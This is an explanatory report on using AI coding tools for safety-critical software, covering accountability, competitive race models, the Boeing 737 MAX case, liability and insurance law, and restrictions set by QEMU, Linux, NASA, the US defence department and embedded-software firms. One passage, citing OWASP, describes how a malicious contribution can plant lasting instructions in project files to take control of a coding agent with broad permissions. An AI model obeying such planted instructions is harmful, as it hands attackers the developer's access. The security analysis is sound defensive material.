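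Pilots can't pause a flight to reload the flight control software. They depend on whatever redundancy the designers provided until mechanics can install a corrected version after landing. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air during the November ground stop, according to Travel Noire, and controllers got them down safely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked. Technicians could isolate the faulty sites and restore the network afterwards, but the aircraft needed working links while they were still flying.

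For products like these, the safeguards have to come before release. An agent can draft code for a pacemaker or an aircraft and run it on a test bench without permission to install it in either, and it's hard to think of a saving that would justify granting that permission.

### Who answers for an agent's action

An agent can't lose its job or explain itself to an accident inquiry, so a firm has to decide which people answer for the agent's actions. Amazon placed responsibility on the engineer when it called the December fault user error. That's partly fair if the engineer started the task and could have supervised it. But engineers don't usually design the access system or decide whether a live change needs a second approval. The people who run the system and their managers are responsible for those decisions.

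The firm should therefore assign responsibilities before an agent starts work. Otherwise, blame tends to fall on the last person who acted. The owner of each live system can decide what agents may do there. The engineer who starts a task is responsible for the instructions and for watching the result, and the approver is responsible for understanding the command before approving it. Executives who set usage targets and deadlines are responsible for giving the other three enough time to do this properly.

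The problem remains when an organization buys the work from a supplier. Duffy told senators the ground stop was "our vendor's error", but the same day he asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of the company.

Punishment also needs care, because engineers who expect to be disciplined whenever an agent they used causes an outage have a reason to hide that they used one. If they do, the next investigator will find only a person's name in the log.

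## Why competition pushes firms to adopt early and what holds them back

Executives often set targets and deadlines for using AI because they fear falling behind. Nolan reports that claims of huge productivity gains at AI laboratories have left executives in other industries afraid of missing out. A firm may believe that full checking is worthwhile and still cut it, because a rival might cut its own checking first.

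### A game with two firms

Suppose our firm and a rival make similar infusion pumps, and both use AI tools to write the code. Each can verify its code fully or check it less. The table shows their profits in arbitrary units, with our firm's first.

| | Rival verifies | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Our firm verifies | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Our firm cuts | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If the rival verifies, our firm earns 7 by cutting and 5 by verifying. If the rival cuts, our firm earns 3 by cutting and 2 by verifying. Cutting earns more either way, so it is a dominant strategy. The rival reasons the same way, so both firms cut and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each by verifying. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its payoffs don't include the patients' losses.

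*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which uses a similar table for the race to artificial general intelligence, warns readers to trust only the order of the payoffs. The order is enough to show that cutting dominates, but the effect of a penalty depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

Suppose cutting carries an expected liability of 3, for instance a 10% chance of losing 30. A firm that cuts while its rival verifies now earns 4, less than the 5 it would earn by verifying. If both cut, each earns 0, and either could earn 2 by verifying instead. Each firm now does better by verifying, whatever its rival does.

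The liability has to exceed 2 for this to work. At 1.5, a firm does better by cutting if its rival verifies (5.5 against 5) and by verifying if its rival cuts (2 against 1.5), so one careful firm and one careless firm can coexist. Managers' beliefs also matter. If they put the chance of the loss at 5% when it is really 10%, they act as if the liability were 1.5.

Firms that compete for years might restrain each other even without liability. Suppose each firm verifies until the other cuts verification, then cuts its own permanently. Cutting first raises a firm's profit by 2 once and lowers it by 2 in every later year, so verifying is more profitable if the firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But each firm would need to know whether the other had cut verification, and it can't tell that from signed review records.

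### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

A real firm can also cut checking a little. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which could choose any level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). They suggested that the model could also apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

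Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where the "enmity" e measures how much a team minds losing. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

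In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting someone else win, so the gain is εse/μ. Against that, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and has now made that win more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The two balance when:

s = μ/(en)

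If the formula gives 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

The model's formulas give these results for a few cases:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows capabilities | Disaster risk if everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 42% |

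Information about rivals' capabilities raises the risk because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Extra teams also raise the risk in both columns. But if each team knows only its own capability, they can lower it when skill matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be a capable team that had no need to cut corners.

### How well the model fits safety-critical software

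The model exaggerates the race in some ways. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes its assumption that a disaster hits all firms equally. But a faulty pump harms patients and its maker, while a rival may gain customers. *To regulate or not* (2019) fits this case better because it assumes that safe developers pay extra and move more slowly, and that the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety. A pump maker then has more reason to be careful, as long as courts or customers make it pay for the harm.

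Certification also limits the race to adopt AI. A firm can't openly skip a required check to beat its rivals, though it can do the check badly. Buyers may pay more for a safer product, and a firm that waits can learn from others' failures. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the standard theory that waiting becomes more valuable as mistakes become more harmful, unless the winner gains so much that no firm will accept coming second.

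These restraints vary by sector. The entries below are broad judgements.

| Sector | Do all rivals face a check before sale? | Do buyers reward safety? | Can a late entrant learn from failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Yes, but makers do much of the checking | Partly; airlines also want low training costs | Yes, from published accident investigations |
| Cars | Yes in the EU; US makers certify their own cars | They reward crash-test ratings but can't judge code | Partly, from recall notices |
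| Medical devices | Usually, with an easier US route for devices like existing ones | Hospitals may; patients rarely choose | Partly, from incomplete public reports |
| Railway signalling and nuclear protection | Yes | Yes; a few expert buyers write it into contracts | Yes, though designs differ |
| Industrial equipment | Depends on the country and the machine | Yes, if the customer demands a SIL certificate | Little; many failures stay private |

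The model therefore fits railways and nuclear plants worst. It fits car software better because buyers can compare visible features and makers can release updates often. In every sector, a late entrant learns less about AI tools than about products, because an accident report describes what the product did but may not identify the tool that wrote the code.

### How the pressure reaches engineers

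Executives who worry about rivals pass that pressure on to engineers through shorter deadlines or tracked metrics. In *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, Jacobs relays a 2025 New York Times account in which engineers described teams cut to half their size and features due in days instead of weeks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called for faster work so that competitors would not gain ground. Using AI was technically optional, but engineers said they needed it to meet output goals that affected their performance reviews.

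Amazon's leaders later set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget. People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates* describes an internal document, first reported by Business Insider, in which Amazon expected most teams to triple their release speed and at least 25 to aim for ten times the output. The document also cited Goodhart's law, the idea that people distort a measure once it becomes a target.

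Some Amazon employees had an AI agent do needless work to raise their usage scores, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Hale in *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*. Tokens are the units in which AI companies measure and bill text. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*.

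In guidelines published on 27 October 2026, Amazon called adoption rates and token counts "deeply flawed" when not tied to results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. If a tool doesn't help with someone's work, Amazon considers that "a finding, not a failing". Managers should still look into unusually low use, and into whether the heaviest users deliver more, EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) reports. An Amazon vice-president told CNBC that the company looks at "feature velocity", which includes launches and successful changes to live products, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. Feature velocity is a better measure than token counts, but it still rewards speed.

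When engineers have targets for AI use, padding their usage with trivial tasks mostly wastes money. On a certified project, the same incentive could do more harm, because an engineer short of her target might give the AI tool a review she should do herself.

Other companies have gone further. He and colleagues cite Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. The company they studied set out to double its output, and its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At the April 2026 level of AI use, developers were making an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, as they would have without AI. The researchers had no issue-tracker data, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

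No study found so far separates a target's effect on quality from the effect of the tools. The doubling company saw no rise in its revert rate, but human review became rarer. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) collected complaints from developers who said that managers had imposed AI tools on them and that common metrics rewarded quantity over quality. People with grievances are more likely to join such discussions, so the complaints can't show how common the problem is.

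An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people rely on AI so heavily that they have stopped reviewing code altogether. Nolan also cites CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, which counted 1.7 times as many issues in AI-authored pull requests as in human ones. That figure covers AI use in open-source projects and does not measure the effect of usage targets. Giray and colleagues found that companies provide tools more often than training, clear policies or defined objectives. An engineer may therefore know how much she should use a tool, but not when she should stop. It is plausible that targets harm quality by reducing code review, but the evidence is indirect.

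### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how competition can weaken checking even where the law requires it. Airbus launched the fuel-efficient A320neo in December 2010, and Boeing committed to the MAX in August 2011, soon after American Airlines placed a large order with Airbus. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described intense pressure to cut costs and keep to the schedule in its final report on the aircraft (2020), and the programme had a countdown clock in a conference room.

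Both manufacturers needed certification, but the FAA had delegated much of the work to authorised representatives, Boeing employees who acted for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS, the function later involved in both crashes, activated unexpectedly. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found that at least four authorised representatives knew of this result and that none of them reported it to the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

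Buyers did not reward safety in this case. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. This gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

Other official investigations agree on much of this. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement caused by MCAS but not the alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. But in January 2020 a committee appointed by the Transportation Department judged that the certification system, including delegation, was effective overall, and proposed improvements. So the case is stronger evidence against delegating to people whose employer can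 pressure them than against delegation itself.

The MAX also shows the limits of liability. Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, and the grounding cost it far more. In the two-firm game, a penalty on that scale should have made verification the better choice, but it didn't, probably because decision-makers thought a crash was very unlikely.

Some of the Boeing case does not apply to AI tools. People wrote the MCAS software, and it did what Boeing had specified, so faster coding would not have caused or prevented the crashes. A manager also can't intimidate an AI reviewer like an employee who could lose their job, but can still choose its settings or ignore its report. The lesson about independence does apply, because a company under pressure can obtain every required signature from people who don't feel free to object.

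### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic faced a similar choice about its own safety rules. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

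Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that promises binding only the company made little sense while competitors raced ahead. In the Armstrong model, this is the case of a leader with a rival close behind.

Chris Painter of METR told the magazine he feared that danger could now grow gradually, without any single moment that raised an alarm. A more general objection is that every competitor can use the same argument, and a pledge is worth little if it lapses once it becomes hard to keep. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer that refuses to slow down helps create the conditions it cites.

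The policy covers the development of AI models, not their use in writing software for aircraft or pumps. A pump maker is in a better position than Anthropic was. Regulators hold its rivals to the same rules, so it doesn't have to slow down alone.

### Liability for defective software

The expected liability in the two-firm game has a close counterpart in European law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Pumps sold before then stay under the old rules. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the maker was careless. The maker can't exclude this liability by contract.

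A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had until the same date to adopt. The German cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025, which then had to go through parliament. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Patients and companies therefore have to check the national statute before relying on the new rules.

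The directive does apply to a firm that used AI and kept poor records. Liability depends on whether the pump was defective, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the code. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

A firm that kept no records may be unable to disclose who reviewed a function, and the duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal. But the court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her claim is likely to be true. The firm may try to rebut this presumption, but it would need the review and test records it didn't keep, so keeping poor records is probably a bad risk.

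The company that supplied the AI coding tool is less exposed to liability. Under the directive's recitals, source code alone counts as information, not as a product, and a coding tool is not normally a component of the pump. The pump maker could still sue the supplier if their contract allows it.

US law is less uniform, and courts in different states disagree on when software counts as a product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over medical devices with full FDA premarket approval. Pacemakers usually need this approval, so liability may be weakest for some of the devices whose failure is most dangerous.

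### Cybersecurity rules, recalls and insurance

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements. It exempts most medical devices, type-approved cars and certified aircraft equipment, which have their own rules, so it matters more to makers of industrial controllers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will also have to list software components and keep technical documentation for at least ten years. The most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

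A firm with poor documentation could therefore violate the act even if nobody has been hurt. The act doesn't require firms to record which lines an AI tool wrote, so a firm could comply and still be unable to trace a fault to the tool. The act also deals with security, and the pump that counts clock hours has no security vulnerability.

Recall rules apply regardless of how a firm wrote its code. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell the regulator and must fix the cars for free. Good records can make a recall smaller. If one version of an AI tool confused degrees with radians, a firm that logged its use can check just the functions that version wrote, instead of searching all its code or recalling more cars than necessary. However, over-the-air software updates are making recalls cheaper. Tesla used one for its 2023 recall of about two million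 cars. Drivers get the fix sooner, but the carmaker has less to fear from releasing a fault.

Insurance can weaken liability's restraint on firms by moving the loss to the insurer, but some insurers are now refusing to take it on. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, including one for product liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI, intended for policies such as directors' and professional liability. Courts have yet to settle whether such exclusions would apply to an injury from a pump because an AI tool wrote part of its code.

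If the exclusion holds, the firm bears the loss itself and has more reason to verify, but only if it can pay. In the game, a 10% chance of losing 30 costs a wealthy firm 3 on average. A start-up with assets of 12 can lose at most 12, so its expected liability is 1.2, and it still gains by cutting checks if its rival verifies. The injured patient may then receive very little.

Exclusions can also discourage firms from logging their use of AI, because an insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, which is difficult if nothing shows that AI wrote the faulty function. Insurers can respond by asking about AI use before they issue a policy, since a false answer may void the cover. They could also offer cheaper cover to firms that keep complete logs.

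## What organisations restrict today and on what grounds

Despite the pressure to adopt AI quickly, many organisations limit how their engineers use it. A restriction is any rule that bans AI use in development, limits it or sets conditions on it. Some restrictions cover all AI-written code. Others apply only to safety-critical software, particular tasks, particular people or an agent's permissions. Some of the strictest published rules come from volunteer projects, which adopted them mainly for reasons other than safety.

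### Open-source projects that refuse AI-written code

Makers of safety-critical products also build on open-source software. Some want to run Linux inside their products, and others test embedded code on QEMU, a program that imitates a processor so engineers can run software before the hardware exists.

In April 2024, Gentoo, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools. Its council cited copyright, quality and ethics, and said it could reconsider if a tool without those problems appeared. The NetBSD operating system project adopted its own restriction in May 2024. It presumes that code from a language model is "tainted", meaning that its licence is in doubt, and requires developers to get written approval from the project's core team before adding any.

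Since June 2025, QEMU's documented policy has been to decline any contribution that the project knows or suspects was written with AI. Contributors may still use AI for research, static analysis and debugging, provided they don't include its output in the contribution.

QEMU restricts AI-generated code on legal grounds. Every contributor signs the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. A model's output may resemble copyrighted code from its training data, so they may not be able to sign truthfully. In *docs*, an earlier draft of the rule, Berrangé expected the law to become clearer and the tools to mature, and advised starting "strict and safe" and relaxing the rule later.

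QEMU also allows exceptions. A contributor explains what she wants to use AI for and tries to agree with the project on why she can still credibly sign the certificate. Bonzini writes in *docs/code-provenance* that an exception doesn't solve the copyright problem and only records that the project is comfortable with the argument. Draft wording for the same document bars maintainers from granting exceptions for their own patches, much as independence rules stop programmers from approving their own code.

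In May 2026 Paolo Bonzini proposed a looser policy in a patch to QEMU's *docs/devel*. It would accept AI-assisted tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, according to the summary in FeedBagel's *QEMU Proposes Limited Acceptance of AI-Assisted Code Contributions*. Contributors would disclose their AI use in a line beginning "AI-used-for". Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* reports two reasons for keeping the remaining limits. A community project lacks a company's legal resources, so even an unfounded dispute could distract it for a long time. AI also reduces the work of writing patches but not of reviewing them, since reviewers can't assume that the submitter has read every line.

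Small and mechanical changes probably carry less copyright risk because they contain little original expression, but the size of a change is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. For example, raising an engine's speed limit from 6,000 to 60,000 rpm adds one character to the code.

### The Linux kernel's named person

The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accepts AI-assisted code if a named human submitter takes full responsibility for it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the submitter to review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing and add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the patch's origin. An AI agent must not add that line. The kernel's maintainers therefore think that a person can certify AI-assisted code after reviewing it, whereas QEMU's ban is based on the assumption that people generally can't.

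The Linux kernel's rule on AI code came out of a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The text shipped with Linux 7.0.

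Linux kernel contributors at first had to disclose the AI tool and model version in an "Assisted-by" line. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, objected that naming models gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little or no useful information. He proposed the plain label "Assisted-by: LLM", and a later copy of the kernel documentation's *coding assistants* page has that wording. In July 2026, developers in a kernel mailing list thread on *Documentation* changes also discussed a patch that would remove the disclosure requirement.

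Brauner may be right about what a kernel reviewer needs, since the reviewer has to read the patch whichever model helped write it. But if a model version later turns out to be faulty, a company that uses Linux in a medical scanner might need to know which patches came from it, and the short label can't show that.

Neither project varies its AI rule with the harm a fault could cause. A keyboard driver and a scanner driver need the same sign-off, so the scanner's maker has to assess that harm itself when it decides which parts of Linux to use and how to verify them.

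### NASA's limit on safety-critical use

NASA grades its restrictions on AI by potential harm. *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, topic 8.25 of NASA's software engineering handbook, recommends that projects limit AI to applications that aren't safety-critical until agency policy evolves. A project can use AI in safety-critical applications if the appropriate authority approves a documented AI safety case and risk controls. The safety case should describe the hazards, such as invented output or unsafe tool use, along with the countermeasures, the operating conditions and the remaining risk.

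The topic mainly concerns AI inside NASA's systems, such as a model that helps a spacecraft choose a landing site. Much of its advice covers training data, monitoring in operation, and drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the training data. A compiled function doesn't drift in that sense, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the topic also covers development and agents that use tools, so a cautious project might apply the limit to a coding agent too.

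Later on the same page, NASA allows AI in safety-critical code if the project draws up and vets a plan for developing, training and testing it. The project must also be able to explain why it is using AI there and whether the AI will act without other checks. The two passages are compatible if the vetted plan forms part of the approved safety case. But NASA also writes that there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles, so a manager could cite the page to approve or refuse a proposal.

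A separate rule fits AI-written code better. SWE-146, part of NASA's software engineering requirements, makes the project manager define the project's approach to generating source code automatically. In its NASA wording, the approach has to cover:

- verification and validation of the generating tool
- version control of the tool and its data
- the limits and allowable scope of generated code
- verification of generated code to the same standards as hand-written code
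- monitoring of actual use against planned use
- procedures for manual changes to generated code
- version control of the tool's input, its output and any later modifications

NASA added the phrase "the same software standards and processes as hand-generated code" in revision C of its requirements, according to the change history in *SWE-146*. Developers could then no longer argue that generated code needs less checking. MISRA takes a similar position on code from language models.

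SWE-146 refers to automatic generation of source code in general, and topic 8.25 lists SWE-146 among the requirements it extends. On a plain reading, a project that uses a language model has to meet that requirement, although NASA appears to have had older generators in mind. NASA's *Topics* describes the handbook's guidance on auto-generated code as covering model-based techniques, in which a tool translates an engineer's diagram into code.

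Suppose a team is writing software for a spacecraft's fuel valves. Its plan might allow a model to write test code and the routines that format temperature readings, but not the code that opens a valve. The team would keep every prompt and output under version control, and would periodically check that nobody had used the model on the valve commands. Validating the tool would be harder. An older edition of NASA's handbook advises projects to validate every version of a code generator, especially if it is updated during the project. A team can't do that with an online model whose provider changes it without notice.

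Applying "the same standards" to AI-generated code can restrict it through rules that don't mention AI. NASA requires every safety-critical component to have a cyclomatic complexity of 15 or lower unless someone with authority grants a waiver. In simple code, cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions plus one, so a function with twelve decisions scores 13. Models in the AUMOVIO study tended to add unnecessary checks for missing data. Three such checks would raise the function's score to 16, and it would need a waiver.

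NASA is more open to using AI for checking. In topic 8.25 it encourages assurance staff to use AI tools to find defects and gaps in coverage, as long as they validate the results. Slides from its Johnson Space Center list interests that include generating test cases from specifications and checking compliance with the agency's requirements. In May 2026 NASA was also promoting the handbook as a resource for analysis and planning with generative AI (NASA, 2026).

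### The US defence department's limits by task

The US Department of Defense (DoD) sorts AI use mainly by task. DoD's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation* considers these uses suitable because their risk is low to moderate, their scope is bounded and people can easily oversee them:

- scripts that set up servers and networks
- first drafts of unit and integration tests, which people must then complete and correct
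- repetitive code, such as routines that copy data from one format to another
- comments and documentation
- suggestions for reorganising existing code, with careful review and retesting

AI use is restricted in high-risk areas. AI should generally not write or change code that controls who can log in and what they may do. It must not write or change encryption routines, for which developers should use vetted libraries. Developers must not enter classified or export-controlled material into any commercial AI tool.

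The fourth area is safety-critical and mission-critical software, including anything tied to life, weapons or physical force. Here AI may help review logs or documentation but may not generate executable logic. The guidance also allows AI to critique human-written code in high-risk areas, under the same validation and audit controls. DoD adds that such software must follow "formal methods and certified workflows". Read literally, this is stricter than civil aviation's rules, which allow formal proof but don't require it.

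The department also distinguishes "chat-oriented programming", in which developers write structured prompts, keep versions of them and reuse them, from "VIBE programming", in which they adjust prompts on the fly and keep no record. DoD accepts that VIBE programming may speed up prototyping, but warns that in high-assurance settings it can introduce unvetted logic and invented code, and make the team's decisions impossible to trace. The department wants policies that restrict the practice and strict checks before any of the output reaches a shared system.

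The guidance also advises against using a chatbot in a web browser, because it leaves no trace in the project's records. Assistants inside a code editor need strong local controls and peer review. The department prefers tools that connect directly to the development system, where it can log prompts and enforce policy automatically.

DoD's guidance covers agents only briefly. DoD considers fully autonomous coding agents unready for widespread or mission-critical use and leaves them to future guides. For now, it gives developers one line of advice on agent platforms, which is to use guardrails, limits on execution and automatically enforced policy. The guidance doesn't specify which commands an agent may run, who approves them or whether the agent may access a live system.

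The text is also unfinished. Its section on high-risk uses is still marked as a draft that should not yet be disseminated, and guidance on governance is "coming soon". A contractor can take the text as a sign of the department's thinking, but would need to check its contract for binding terms.

### Rules about people, permissions and timing

Some restrictions depend on who is using the tool, such as Amazon's disputed sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), published by the French and German cybersecurity agencies ANSSI and BSI, warns more generally that the tools are no substitute for experienced developers and recommends a systematic risk analysis before a company introduces them.

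The two agencies also want companies to expand quality assurance to match any gain in developers' productivity. Under this advice, the company with ten reviewers whose programmers doubled their output to 6,000 lines a day would need to add reviewers to keep the higher output. This is one of the few rules that directly address code being written faster than it can be checked, but in the recommendation itself the agencies don't say how much more checking is enough.

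Other rules limit an agent's permissions, mainly for security reasons. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, warns that an agent with a developer's full permissions and automatic approval can install packages, change any file and alter the system that builds the product. An attacker who gains control of such an agent can do as much damage as one who has taken over the developer's computer. The attacker may not need to break in, because agents read instruction files in the project, and a malicious contribution can add lasting instructions to those files.

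Defra, the UK's environment department, places narrow restrictions on AI coding assistants. It tells developers to add a file that keeps the assistants away from passwords and other secrets. It also requires AI-written code to pass a static analyser before developers merge it into the main code.

A restriction can also be temporary. In July 2026 OpenAI described suspending internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, then restoring it once certain conditions were in place. The model was not being used for safety-critical work, but an agent that goes wrong on a test bench calls for much the same response. A company that sets its own conditions and judges when it has met them has an interest in resuming work quickly. NASA's recommendation gives the decision to an approving authority, which helps only if that authority is free to refuse.

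### What four embedded-software companies allow

Published policies reveal little about private companies. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, interviewed ten senior experts at four companies that make embedded software, the kind that runs inside a machine or device. The companies differed widely in what they did with AI:

| Company | What its experts described |
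|---|---|
| Communications, 1,000 to 10,000 employees | Frequent use of AI to generate test cases; a dedicated team that experiments and spreads knowledge |
| Electronics, over 10,000 employees | A move towards pipelines in which several agents write, compile, test and deploy code |
| Energy control, under 1,000 employees | An assistant in agent mode, custom agents for unit tests and instruction files that all developers share |
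| Machinery, over 10,000 employees | Strict internal policies and blocked access to external AI tools; developers must rewrite an assistant's code before using it |

The study groups participants' accounts into eleven practices. Four concern the technical work: building pipelines of agents, structuring code and documents so that models can read them, feeding compiler errors back to the model, and using AI for tests. Four concern control: managing prompts, keeping an engineer in charge, checking compliance and licences, and recording versions. The other three are training, standard connections between AI tools and company systems, and shared experiments.

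Several of the companies require internal approval before AI-generated code goes into production. The experts agreed that human review is indispensable for safety-critical and compliance-critical software. They thought companies could reduce it for documentation, test generation and builds that never reach customers.

It is questionable whether test generation belongs on that list. On a certified project, tests are part of the safety evidence, and a model that misinterprets a requirement can generate tests with the same error. Reduced review seems reasonable for draft tests that an engineer will later check against the requirements, but much less reasonable for the final test used to verify a pump's dose limit.

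Some of the fourteen challenges explain why companies hold back. Nobody has an established way to certify what an agent produces while the models keep changing. The experts also worried about varying output and dependence on outside providers, which are both obstacles to tool qualification, and were unsure who owns the generated code. One expert said his company could retrieve a ten-year-old compiler from its archive but could not store a language model that way. Engineers supporting a car for a decade or more would still have a faulty function, but might be unable to reproduce how it was produced.

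Other challenges are organisational: a lack of skills, fear among developers, departments that don't share what they learn, and leaders who want AI but provide neither a mandate nor resources. At the electronics company, developers hesitated to try AI because learning it made them look less productive on the company's metrics. Output metrics can therefore discourage AI use among developers who haven't yet learned the tools, though they can encourage it among those who have.

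That company also wants all its internal tools to support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to connect to other software, so that its agents "don't have any limitations". This goal contradicts the principle of least privilege, which limits each agent to the access its task requires. Sun and Staron present the protocol as a route to secure access that a company can audit. It can be, but only if someone decides what each agent may do through it.

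Ten experts can't represent the industry, and the researchers chose people who were already working on AI adoption, so companies with no interest in AI are missing. The study reports what the experts believed and did, but it contains no fault counts, so it can't show whether the machinery company's block made its products safer than the electronics company's.

Some engineers avoid AI for reasons other than a company rule. In the survey by Giray and colleagues, 20% of respondents did not use generative AI, mainly because they lacked the time or skills, saw no need for it or thought the tools immature. Low AI use at a company is therefore weak evidence that the company restricts it.

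### The grounds and the evidence behind them

Copyright, security and safety call for different rules, even when they all lead to a ban.

| Who made the rule | Main grounds | Basis for them |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo and NetBSD | Copyright; for Gentoo, also quality and ethics | Unsettled law and general concerns about the tools |
| QEMU | Copyright; in the 2026 proposal, also reviewers' time | Unsettled law and the project's limited resources |
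| Linux kernel documentation | Licensing, and a person who answers for each patch | Agreement among maintainers |
| NASA | Safety | General properties of AI, such as confident but wrong output |
| DoD | Safety, security and traceability | Known types of error |
| ANSSI and BSI | Security and the capacity to check code | Known types of attack |
| Sun and Staron's four companies | Certification, reproducibility, ownership and security | Ten experts' experience |

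Accountability is the most common concern. The kernel's maintainers want a signature, NASA wants prompts and outputs kept under version control, and the defence department wants to know which model and prompt produced each piece of code. Most of the organisations also keep a person in charge of review, and several require AI-written code to pass the same checks as any other code.

The grounds given for restrictions rarely include measured fault rates. The defence department's guidance cites three sources with figures, two on productivity and one on adoption. The productivity gains range from 4% in sustained work to 55% on particular tasks. Its warning about safety-critical code describes what could go wrong but does not estimate how often it does.

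If a mistake could kill someone and nobody knows how often a tool makes such mistakes, a temporary limit is defensible. The copyright rules don't depend on fault data, since a function with no faults could still infringe someone's rights.

Whether a ban is based on copyright or safety matters when circumstances change. If courts settled the copyright question, QEMU's main reason for banning AI-generated code would disappear, but a pump maker would know no more about whether AI-written dose limits are safe. A formal proof that a function is correct would not resolve QEMU's copyright concerns. A pump maker that copies an open-source ban because it looks cautious may therefore keep it too long or drop it for the wrong reason.

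### Hidden use and the limits of detection

A ban on AI-written code is hard to enforce because the code carries no reliable sign of its origin. An engineer can use her phone to ask a model for a function, then retype the answer. If she instead asks for an explanation and writes very similar code herself, it isn't obvious whether she has broken the rule.

Tools for detecting AI-written code offer little help. *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code* (Pan et al., 2024) tested five detectors and found that they did poorly at telling AI-written programs from human ones. Both detectors and models have changed since then. Safety-critical code may be especially hard to classify because strict coding rules make different authors' work look alike.

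Even a fairly good AI detector would produce many false accusations. Suppose that contributors used AI for 200 of 1,000 patches, and that a detector flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 160 AI-assisted patches and 80 written without AI, so a third of the accusations would be false. It would also miss 40 AI-assisted patches. QEMU's rule covers suspected as well as known use, so maintainers don't have to prove that a contributor used AI, but an honest contributor has no sure way to show that she didn't.

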